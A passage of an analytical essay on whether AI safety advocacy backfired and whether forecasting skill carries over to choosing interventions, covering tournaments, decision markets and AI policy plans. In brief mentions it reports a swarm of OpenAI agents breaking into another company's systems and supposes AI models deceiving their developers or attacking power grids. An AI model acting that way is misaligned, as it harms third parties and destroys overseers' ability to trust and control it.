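The experts also contradicted each other. Four thought some campaigners sounded too extreme, while David Krueger thought the community was too timid about saying that AI might take over. Three opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work because researchers then had no capable models to experiment on. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, since ChatGPT had got the attention of governments and the public.

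Interviewing experts reveals possible causes that an outsider would miss, but it can't replace a control group. All 17 experts were guessing about how history would otherwise have gone. Their errors probably overlap, because they had read many of the same essays and knew many of the same people. Four of them also complained that the community defers too much to a few leaders. If they all share a mistaken belief about what Google would have done without OpenAI, interviewing 17 more people from the same community won't correct it.

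### From total failure to no difference

Landau-Taylor (2025) gives the harshest overall verdict in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, writing that the people who warned about AI "have caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". Much of his evidence concerns the funding and founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that from 2015 to 2022 leaders of the effective altruism movement openly helped these companies recruit, for instance by inviting them to its conferences. He compares this to environmentalists causing companies to build coal plants by opposing nuclear power.

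His most striking evidence is his memory of asking two leaders of the community in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected a campaign about the dangers of AGI to help when it might inspire people to build it. He writes that both already knew the argument and agreed that this could happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. This suggests that the harm was foreseeable, although it is one man's account of private conversations 12 years earlier. He also admits that his own prediction was off, because he had imagined a contest with foreign governments rather than one between American companies.

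The essay lists what the community did without estimating what would have happened otherwise, which makes its comparison with coal weaker than it looks. A country that rejects nuclear power still has to get electricity from somewhere, so the alternative is fairly easy to work out. Who would have funded AGI research if Thiel and Tallinn had not is much harder to determine. Landau-Taylor also sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so the "fate" he can point to so far is faster AI development, not the catastrophe the community feared.

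He does make a testable prediction. If the community convinces the US government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he expects the government to fund and organise AI development for military purposes instead of stopping it. A correct forecast is better evidence for a theory than an explanation fitted to past events, but even if this one came true, it would not show whether the warnings had caused the government's decision.

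In a LessWrong discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one reader called the essay the best sociological account of the community's efforts they had seen, though they disagreed with much of it. Others objected that it treats people who often disagree as one movement with one plan. Several pointed out that it barely mentions technical safety research. Landau-Taylor argues that delaying AI is pointless because American institutions are getting worse, but many people who want a delay want it to give researchers time to make progress. If that research has made AI safer, that benefit should be weighed against any harm the community's efforts have caused.

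By contrast, the former sceptic who answered Matthews thought that AI might have developed in much the same way without the community, and that films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines. Others who replied to Matthews defended the community's record.

These verdicts differ mainly in what they assume about a world without the community:

| | Others would have done the safety work | Others would not have done it |
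|---|---|---|
| **The race would have happened anyway** | The community made little difference | The community helped |
| **The race would not have happened** | The community did harm | It depends on which effect was larger |

Landau-Taylor's view belongs in the bottom row, the former sceptic's view in the top left and the defenders' views in the top right. The evidence about the laboratories favours the top row, but with a large qualification: the race might otherwise have started some years later. The effect of losing those years is the hardest part to judge, because it was harmful only if people would have used them to make AI safer.

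People can easily judge harms and benefits by different standards without noticing. Someone who defends the community may say that the race was coming anyway but that nobody else would have done the safety research. A critic may say the reverse. Either could be right, but each needs separate evidence about the race and about the safety research, judged by the same standard. If the existence of other ambitious founders excuses the community for OpenAI, then the existence of other capable researchers reduces its credit for OpenAI's safety work.

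## Is choosing interventions a separate skill from forecasting?

Nobody in AI strategy has shown, over many decisions, that they can tell helpful plans from harmful ones. If someone had, people who disagree about the AI safety community's record could settle part of their argument. Forecasters have scored their predictions since the 1980s. If those scores also measured skill at choosing interventions, a funder could let the best forecasters make its decisions.

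### What a tournament measures

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the eurozone by a certain date, and the organisers score them once they know what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that this score squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If the event really has an 80% chance, the forecaster's expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would give 0.20 and saying 50% would give 0.25, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

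The psychologist Philip Tetlock held his first forecasting tournament in 1984 and published two decades of results in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock said in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that when the experts were 85% confident, they were right about 65% or 70% of the time. On some kinds of question, they struggled to beat simple rules such as assuming the current trend would continue. Educated people who merely followed the news did about as well as specialists.

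Tetlock then tested how good forecasters could become. From 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete on hundreds of questions about world affairs. According to Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future*, Tetlock's team won the first two years so easily that IARPA cancelled the rest of the contest. The team selected good forecasters, trained them, put them in groups and used algorithms to combine their answers. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The top 2% of participants became known as superforecasters.

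Some of these results are disputed. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* describes a 2024 reanalysis by Hauenstein and colleagues, who pointed out that participants could choose which questions to answer and when. Someone who answers late, when the outcome is nearly certain, can score better without having better judgement.

Forecasting skill doesn't even carry over smoothly from one subject to another. Hickman describes Marc Koehler, a former American diplomat who had worked on China for years. Koehler finished in the top 2% overall, but he did badly on questions about China and much better on those about Africa, where he had never worked. His detailed picture of China made it harder for him to notice when events contradicted it. The founder of an AI laboratory might have the same trouble with AI.

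Forecasters in tournaments are mostly asked to predict what will happen. To predict whether Greece will leave the eurozone, a forecaster needs to guess what European governments will do, but not which of their options would work best. *Mantic Monday*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, lists important questions that prediction markets neglect, such as whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions often take years to resolve, or nobody can agree on how to resolve them.

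Tetlock has been cautious about using his own methods to choose actions. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that forecasting tournaments were still at an early stage. In the later EA Global conversation, the interviewer asked whether someone deciding how much effort to put into an election should consult superforecasters about the risk of war under each candidate. Tetlock doubted that superforecasting was ready for this. He thought it would take a dedicated and politically diverse team, and nobody had assembled one.

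### Replaying history in a game

IARPA later funded research on the missing kind of question. Its FOCUS programme tested counterfactual forecasts, which are judgements about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Organisations make such judgements whenever they review a failure and decide what they should have done, but IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that hardly anyone had measured whether the judgements, or the lessons people drew from them, were right.

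Tetlock's example is the end of the Cold War. Conservatives said that President Reagan had won it, and liberals said that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Each claim depends on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which nobody can observe.

A computer can rerun a game, though. FOCUS used simulations, including the strategy game *Civilization 5*, in which several civilisations trade, expand and fight. The organisers can play a game to the end, return to an earlier turn, change one decision and play on. Participants who have seen only the original history predict what happens in the changed one, and the organisers can score them as they would in an ordinary tournament. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* reports that hundreds of people made such predictions and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no scores.

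One IARPA-funded contest offers a little evidence on whether the two skills go together. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three trained for an hour on one of five simulations and for three hours on a method of analysis, then spent 12 hours answering 18 "what if" questions. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes made the team's score slightly worse, by 0.0019, than a plain average of the three members' answers. Including each member's earlier forecast in the average along with the final one improved the score by 0.0066.

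The extra weight should have helped if people who are accurate about what did happen also tend to be accurate about what would have happened. But all these differences are tiny, and weighting can't help much in a team of only three people. The result is a reason to doubt that plain forecasting scores identify good counterfactual forecasters, but it doesn't show that they can't.

Another American military research agency, DARPA, asked people to choose policies as well as make predictions. Its Ground Truth project built four simulated societies and hid the rules that drove them. Research teams had to work out the causes, predict what would happen next and recommend policies to reach a given goal. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues took part, and discuss the project in *Does big data serve policy?* (2022). The task was closer to a founder's or campaigner's work than any forecasting tournament is,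 because a team could predict a society well and still recommend the wrong policy for it.

Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who learn to reason well about simulated worlds will do better in the real one.

### Predicting what an experiment will find

Real experiments avoid that leap, because researchers can score predictions made before a randomised trial against its results. Two large studies collected such predictions, and their findings were nearly opposite.

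For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope paid almost 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The workers earned a point for each pair of presses, and 18 groups had different reasons to try hard. Some received money for each hundred points, some earned money for a charity, and others only learned how well previous workers had done. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three groups. Workers averaged 1,521 points with no extra payment, 2,029 with one cent per hundred points, and 2,175 with ten cents per hundred. The experts then predicted the averages for the other 15 groups.

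The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Senior professors and widely cited researchers did no better than the other experts. The experts came closer to the exact figures than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from worst to best.

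For someone choosing between interventions, ranking them correctly may matter more than predicting their exact effects. Suppose that three plans would lower a risk by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. One adviser predicts 10, 20 and 30, which is ten times too high, but picks the best plan. Another predicts 2, 3 and 2, which is off by only one point each time, but recommends the second plan and so loses a third of the possible benefit. A forecasting tournament would rank the second adviser far above the first. However, the first adviser's optimism becomes dangerous when the choice is whether to act at all, because it can make a useless plan look worthwhile.

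Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week programmes meant to get people to exercise. Thirty scientists from 15 universities designed the programmes, and 61,293 members of an American gym chain took part. About 45% of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase in weekly visits, of between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a small bonus for coming back after missing a planned workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

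The researchers also asked public health professors, practitioners of applied behavioural science and members of the public to predict the results. None of the groups could tell which programmes would work best. The correlation between forecasts and results was about 0.02, and the forecasters greatly overestimated how much the programmes would help.

Part of the contrast comes from the treatments. In the key-pressing experiment, paying workers a cent per hundred points raised their effort by a third, and most people can guess that money will motivate more than a short message. Most of the gym programmes shared a core of planning, reminders and small rewards, so forecasters had to judge which of many small additions would matter. DellaVigna and Pope's experts also had three real results to start from, and ten minutes at a keyboard is easier to imagine than a month of deciding whether to go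 to the gym.

Random measurement error also lowers the correlation when the real differences between programmes are small. If the true effects vary about as much as the error, even someone who knew every true effect would reach a correlation of only √(1/2), or about 0.71. That can't explain a correlation near zero, but it means the gym forecasters were probably a little better than they looked.

The choices in AI strategy resemble the gym study more than the keyboard experiment. Someone deciding between two kinds of safety research, or two wordings of a bill, has to compare plans that both sound sensible, with few past results to go on. The people affected will also react to each other, which gym members hardly do.

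### Can AI systems do it better?

AI models have become good at predicting the results of some experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the model's training data. In most of these experiments, people read a text and then gave their opinions, so the experiments were closer to the keyboard task than to the gym.

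*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a skill closer to choosing an intervention. Forecasters compared two research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and judged which had worked better. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, did no better than chance on the full set of pairs without special training.

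This is the best evidence that choosing between actions takes something other than general ability, and that practice with feedback can supply it. The experts knew the field and o3 could reason well, but neither had seen thousands of pairs of ideas with their results. But the pairs came from published papers, so they leave out most ideas that failed completely.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has since tested plain forecasts, conditional forecasts and forecasts of interventions on the same models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 AI models written reports on simulated worlds. The researchers could replay each world 1,000 times with different random events and compare a model's forecast with the true probability instead of a single outcome.

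The intervention questions used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The models predicted how many people would catch the disease, first with no vaccine and then if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received one. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Models with higher general ability tended to be more accurate both without a vaccine (a correlation of 0.75) and with one (0.67).

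The models did worse at conditional forecasts. Researchers told them one true fact about what would happen later in a strategy game like *Civilization* and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about 90% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the fact did not make the forecasts more accurate.

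Lee and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy in forecasting epidemics under vaccination with their scores on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting real events. The correlation was 0.45 across the 17 models with scores on both. That suggests the two abilities overlap moderately, but the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.88, so the data are consistent with anything from no overlap to a strong one. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting where they could choose, and the models might do better with more reasoning.

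An epidemic is also an easy test. The report gave the disease's properties, and a vaccine can hardly increase infections in the simulation, so a model never had to work out whether the intervention helped or harmed. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 extra gold, which could more easily have unexpected effects. But the rivals in that game followed fixed rules, and the researchers warn that skill in it may not transfer to settings where opponents adapt as people do. Founding a laboratory is suspected to have done harm through that kind of adaptation.

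### A pause that looks dangerous

A conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker even when it is perfectly accurate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that danger signs will appear, such as AI models caught deceiving their developers, and that developers are much more likely to pause their work if they see these signs.

| | Chance of a pause | Risk of catastrophe without a pause | Risk of catastrophe with a pause |
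|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| No danger signs | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The pause lowers the risk in both rows. Suppose there are 200 such worlds, 100 dangerous and 100 calmer. Developers pause in 80 of the dangerous worlds, and 24 of those end in catastrophe. They also pause in 20 of the calmer worlds, and one of those ends in catastrophe. The overall risk in the 100 worlds with a pause is therefore 25%. Without a pause, catastrophe occurs in 8 of the remaining 20 dangerous worlds and 8 of the remaining 80 calmer ones, for an overall risk of 16%.

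A forecaster who said "25% if they pause, 16% if they don't" would be exactly right and would get an excellent score. But pausing would reduce the risk. If developers never paused, 50 of the 200 worlds (25%) would end in catastrophe, and if they always paused, 35 (17.5%) would. The forecast risk is higher with a pause only because developers mostly pause when they are already in trouble. A government that read the forecasts as the effect of pausing would wrongly conclude that a pause adds 9 percentage points of risk.

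An average forecaster who asked why developers pause would avoid this mistake. A superforecaster who answered the question as asked might not notice that the government was using the answer for another purpose.

### The argument over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would rely on conditional forecasts. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers refund every bet if a stated condition isn't met. A company's board could run one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, then choose the option for which traders predict the higher price.

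Dynomight's June 2025 blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that these markets have the same problem as the pause example. Suppose traders think that firing Elon Musk would slightly help Tesla, but have heard that the chair of the board may secretly want to ruin him. If the chair fired him, the rumour would become more believable, and the chair might go on to damage the company. Traders would therefore expect a low share price if Musk is fired, even though firing him would help.

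Even when market prices determine the decision, they can favour the worse option. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to land the same way on every flip, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads and refund all bets on the other coin. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B because they might learn how it lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the bet will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and traders will get their money back. Dynomight also gives a proof that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe.

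Another blogger, Bolton Bailey, actually ran the coin market. As Dynomight had predicted, traders priced B well above A. But by the time the market closed, they had learned which kind of coin B was, and the prices were correct.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that decision market prices can be badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But he said the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before the decision is made. His remedy is to announce decisions just before making them and to let insiders trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can include waiting as a third option.

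This remedy works in the pause example. If traders set prices after seeing whether there are danger signs, then in a dangerous world they will estimate a 30% risk with a pause and a 40% risk without one, and the comparison will be correct.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a second remedy for cases where decision-makers know something that traders don't: randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise have approved. In the 200 worlds above, this would cancel 5 of the 100 planned pauses. Since 80% of planned pauses are in dangerous worlds, the risk after a cancelled pause would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%, compared with 25% when the pause goes ahead. This comparison would show how much the pause helps. But as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, traders would have to bet on the cancelled pauses separately, because mixing them with the 100 worlds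 where nobody planned a pause would give a misleading 17% risk without a pause.

Dynomight and Hanson agree on more than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them as cautiously as any other correlation, and Hanson accepts that a badly timed market is a bad guide to decisions. They still disagree, mostly about how easily people can arrange the right conditions.

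For large decisions about AI, this looks difficult. Governments and companies hold secret information and often act without notice, and no government is likely to cancel a safety pause at random to learn from the result. Traders also have little reason to bet on a catastrophe, since they could not expect to collect their winnings.

### Has forecasting earned its funding?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that donors in the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with little result. The critic had once been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, and so had some reason to want forecasting to matter. Work on other causes had freed hens from cages, saved lives from malaria and got AI laws passed, but the critic knew of almost no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably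 better decision. The critic thought people kept forecasting because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that much of its influence was confidential, and that it had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior American security officials. In one public example, its forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. The chief executive compared the institute to research groups such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure, but conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" and that fitting conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need was still a big challenge.

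A forecaster from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, agreed that the field had probably received too much money and that most of it had been misspent on platforms and research rather than on helping people make decisions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* also says that even organisations that champion forecasting seldom use it for their own grants and plans.

The reply shows that important people read the institute's forecasts, but not that they made better decisions as a result. The Swift Centre's forecaster mentioned having informed decisions at frontier AI laboratories. One commenter thought this was probably harmful because it might speed those companies up, but admitted that the opposing view was almost as strong. A forecast that helps a laboratory avoid a dangerous release does good, and one that helps it overtake a rival may not, but both would count as examples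 of impact.

The critic's standard is also hard for forecasting to meet. People rarely credit a decision to a single piece of information, and when a forecast persuades a funder to drop a bad plan, there is no visible result to cite. Still, after $100 million had been spent, it would have been reasonable for someone to give forecasts to a randomly chosen half of a group of decision-makers and compare their results with the other half's.

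### What a fair test would need

A test of intervention skill in AI strategy would have to score people on how well they judge the effects of interventions. Before anyone acts, participants would write down what they expect from each option, including doing nothing, and say which they would choose. Assigning the options at random would then be the most reliable way to find out what they changed. For example, a funder with 200 promising applicants and money for 100 could ask participants which kinds of researcher would gain most from a grant, then choose the recipients by lottery. A campaign could try different messages on randomly chosen groups of legislators.

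The outcome would also have to be close to what people care about. A message that wins a legislator's vote for a weak bill might make a strong one harder to pass. If participants earned points for votes, people who are good at winning votes would score well whether or not they made AI safer.

Measuring how well someone chooses interventions takes many decisions. Picking the better of two options 60% of the time would be a valuable skill, but a test would need about 194 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5% significance threshold. A founder may make only one major decision of this kind in a lifetime, so a single success or failure is very weak evidence of the founder's skill.

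To test whether the skill is separate from forecasting, the same people would have to answer both plain forecasting questions and questions about the effects of interventions, on the same subjects. Organisers could score everyone separately on each kind in the first year, then set new questions about effects in the second. If the first year's effect scores predict the second year's results better than equally reliable plain forecasting scores do, intervention skill is at least partly distinct. If plain forecasting scores predict those results just as well, funders could keep using them. The comparison needs far more than 17 participants.

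The test should also let people propose their own plans, because a person who ranks other people's plans well may never think of a good one.

The largest decisions, such as whether to start a laboratory or restrict a country's chips, happen too rarely for any of this. The nearest substitute is a game in which people play rival companies and governments. The organisers run it many times, adding or removing one player's action at random. Such a game could measure who foresees how rivals will react, at least when the rivals are volunteers with little at stake. Organisers can also ask separate panels of proven forecasters to estimate an action's effect, and reward each panel for predicting the other panels' estimates. Panels of superforecasters have used this method, called reciprocal scoring, to rank 13 American policies by their effect on Covid deaths. It gives forecasters a reason to think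 carefully about questions that no event will ever answer, but it also rewards them for a false belief about what a rival will do if all the panels share it.

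## What should someone with a good forecast do before acting on it?

People with a good forecast usually have to decide what to do with it long before a game or tournament can test their judgement. Those who take AI forecasts seriously disagree about how to decide. Anton Leicht wants organisations to take bigger risks on their predictions. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, distrusts plans that work only if their authors are in control. The AI Futures Project has written a detailed plan that is meant to work even if some parties cheat.

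### Betting on one future

Leicht, who blamed the campaigners' failures after 2023 on a lack of strategy, thinks advocates succeed mainly during brief openings, such as the aftermath of the first serious misuse of AI or the first visible wave of job losses. At other times, commercial and geopolitical pressure usually defeats them. An organisation therefore needs its allies, proposals and reputation ready before an opening comes. When AI starts to displace workers, a group that has worked with trade unions for years will get a hearing, while a newcomer will look opportunistic.

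Leicht therefore asks each organisation to pick one narrow prediction, for example that job losses will come before catastrophic misuse, and to build most of its work around it. He accepts that a wrong prediction could leave the organisation "nearly obsolete", but he thinks the field as a whole should be safe if different organisations pick different predictions.

Suppose exactly one of five equally likely kinds of opportunity will arise. An organisation that bets on one kind gains 10 units of influence if it is right and none if it is wrong, while one that hedges gains 1 unit whatever happens. Betting therefore gains 2 units on average, twice as much as hedging. If five organisations each bet on a different kind, they are guaranteed 10 units in total, compared with 5 if they all hedge.

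These figures assume that a wrong bet does no harm. If each wrong bet does 3 units of harm, perhaps by tying AI safety to one political party, the five bets total 10 − 12 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing. Hedging is better if each wrong bet does more than 1.25 units of harm. Leicht says much more about the danger to the organisation that bets wrongly than about the danger to everyone else.

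Leicht's proposal also relies on political forecasts, which AI forecasters have found harder than technical ones. He answers that an organisation only has to see further ahead than its competitors, and he has made checkable predictions himself. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, published in January, Leicht (2026) predicted deadlock in Congress until the November elections, a short opening for legislation once the new Congress met, and renewed deadlock as the presidential primaries approached in late 2027. He advised safety advocates to build their measures into laws that politicians already want. For instance, a child safety law could require companies to test chatbots for deception and flattery instead of checking users' ages.

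Leicht also thought Alex Bores would probably lose the New York primary, and Bores did, though that forecast mostly reflected the odds in a crowded field. The test of Leicht's main prediction starts in January 2027. The largest change of 2026 came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Leicht's earlier essay had allowed for openings of that kind, but nobody could have predicted the timing of this one from the electoral calendar.

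### Doing without control

Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and try to keep some research secret. Outsiders can't see their motives, so they judge by the effect on the balance of power, and they push back. Ngo's examples of this pushback include attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial press coverage and a movement for open-source AI.

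Ngo thinks the most dangerous attitude is believing it is one's job to *ensure* a good outcome. Someone who believes this will respond to resistance by seeking more control, which will provoke more resistance. He prefers work that others will accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or stopping anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He would also rather see competent people in charge than people who already worry about AI, because the danger will become easier to see.

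Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, gives another reason to check whether an intervention will help or harm before estimating the size of its effect. A start-up founder can simply aim for growth because the worst outcome is usually that the company goes bust, but someone who shapes a country's AI laws can do as much harm as good. Politics has few clear rules for avoiding that harm, so Ngo relies on good character, which also makes other people willing to cooperate.

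One reader objected that being virtuous doesn't tell anyone what to do. A scrupulous founder can still misjudge whether rivals will hurry. A later reader of the first essay thought Ngo had underestimated polarisation, because American parties will probably divide over any subject voters care about, however modestly its advocates behave. Ngo's examples of resistance also lack a comparison with rules proposed by other people, and companies fight costly rules no matter who proposes them. The best support for his view may be the week in 2023 when OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to fire Altman and then lost control of the company.

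Leicht and Ngo disagree most sharply about sincerity. Leicht says an organisation must "plausibly" care about the issue it has bet on. Ngo's argument suggests that if the organisation cares only because of the bet, its new allies will eventually notice and feel used.

### A plan that expects cheating

*AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while every other government behaves believably and tries to thwart America when it has reason to.

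The team assumes that both countries will cheat if they can. Under its plan, inspectors from each side would watch the factories that make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side can monitor. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to develop the most dangerous military AI it could, the team calculates that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The team also expects the deal to break down eventually, as arms treaties have, so it wants the main safety research finished within a decade or two.

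OpenAI's founders thought far less about how their rivals would react than AI Futures Project did. But critics still found reactions that AI Futures Project had missed or treated lightly. It argues that China would gain nothing by cheating on an agreement, because a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of success. A reader replied that signing and then cheating would still slow America down, which China might want for its own sake.

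*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the blogger 1a3orn, points out that the deal between the US and China has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe and American ones don't, so the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until China gives in. Under the deal, each country can cripple the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. 1a3orn doubts that either country would sign without knowing how they would settle disputes less drastically. 1a3orn also doubts that China, which leads in many other industries, would think it needed the deal to protect it from an American lead of about eight months.

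The team answered that it would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than the current situation. It added that America would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that inspections can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders and relative power change.

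Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, prefers trial and error to any large plan. The team's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, says that Plan A would allow ten years of trial and error in making AI safe, whereas companies would otherwise have a few months at most. Both sides claim to favour learning from mistakes, but they differ over whether two governments could correct a mistake in the deal itself once each had rebuilt its AI industry around it.

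The assumption of a wise American government matters most for anyone who wants to use the plan, because an adviser has to forecast the president's reaction as well as China's. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists "America would never do it" first among the common criticisms. He replies that agreements often look impossible until a crisis, and cites the lockdowns and cash payments of the Covid pandemic. Those examples show that such a change can happen, but they don't establish how likely this one is.

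Mowshowitz also quotes a suggestion from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. People who disagree about AI could agree now on events that would make them all more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sceptics and worried people could accept this because each side expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause supports his doubt.

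### When one more argument reverses the answer

Even a careful list of reactions may leave out the one that matters most. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would change the direction of someone's efforts and not just the details. Someone who has found one can't be sure there isn't another that would reverse the direction again.

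Ngo's history of the field, *What just happened?*, contains an example. Faster AI progress leaves safety researchers less time to prepare. But some of them argued that it was safer to advance now, because holding back would let easy discoveries and unused computing power pile up, and progress would later come in a dangerous rush. This argument works only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows progress later. Several prominent safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone. If it can, a shortage of chips won't slow progress, and the earlier advances only brought the danger closer.

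Ngo doesn't expect that to happen. He complains that people have so many possible futures to choose from that they could always find an argument for the work they already wanted to do.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks more generally in *Cluelessness* (2016) whether the effects of an action can guide people's choices when they can't foresee most of those effects. Helping a stranger across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it poses little problem for making choices. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and they don't cancel out because nobody knows how to weigh them and nothing makes them equal.

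The founder imagined at the start is in the second position. The risk is 20% if the founder stays out and (15 + 13p)% if the founder enters, where p is the chance of drawing in rivals. If the evidence only places p between 30% and 50%, the risk after entry is between 18.9% and 21.5%, so the founder can't tell whether entering lowers the risk.

One reply is that people have to act on some estimate, so they should use the best one they have. At a p of 40%, the founder would stay out by a margin of 0.2 points, which settles the choice but gives no reason for confidence in it. Another reply is to look for actions that do well across the whole range, though few large interventions in AI qualify. In later work, Greaves suggested choosing projects aimed directly at the long-run future, so that the main effect is at least the intended one, but most of the AI interventions suspected of backfiring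 already had that aim.

Someone who waits to act until they know all the consequences is also making a choice with unknown consequences. Their uncertainty therefore gives them no reason to prefer inaction, but it does give them a reason to prefer steps that people can undo or learn from. Bostrom similarly advised against hasty, irrevocable action.

Ngo, by contrast, says he can't reason reliably enough on this scale to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He would instead withhold power from people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals. But identifying those people requires the same counterfactual judgement that he says he can't make reliably. He also asks people to discuss their record honestly, which is easier to check.

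### Whether to publish a warning

Suppose a researcher has correctly worked out that in about a year AI models will be able to break into the systems that run power grids, without human help. If the researcher says nothing, the chance of a disastrous attack is 10%. Publishing would set off several reactions, and the researcher estimates each one:

| Who reacts | What they do | Chance that they do it | Change in risk if they do | Expected change |
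|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operators | Repair weak points | 50% | −3 points | −1.5 |
| AI companies | Add safeguards before release | 50% | −2 points | −1 |
| Criminals | Prepare to use the capability | 50% | +1 point | +0.5 |
| Rival developers and states | Hurry to get the capability first | p | +5 points | +5p |

The total is −2 + 5p, so publishing helps if p is below 40% and does harm if p is above it. This sum leaves out any effect the reactions have on each other. If a race gave defenders less time and so halved the benefit of the repairs and safeguards, the threshold would fall to 32%.

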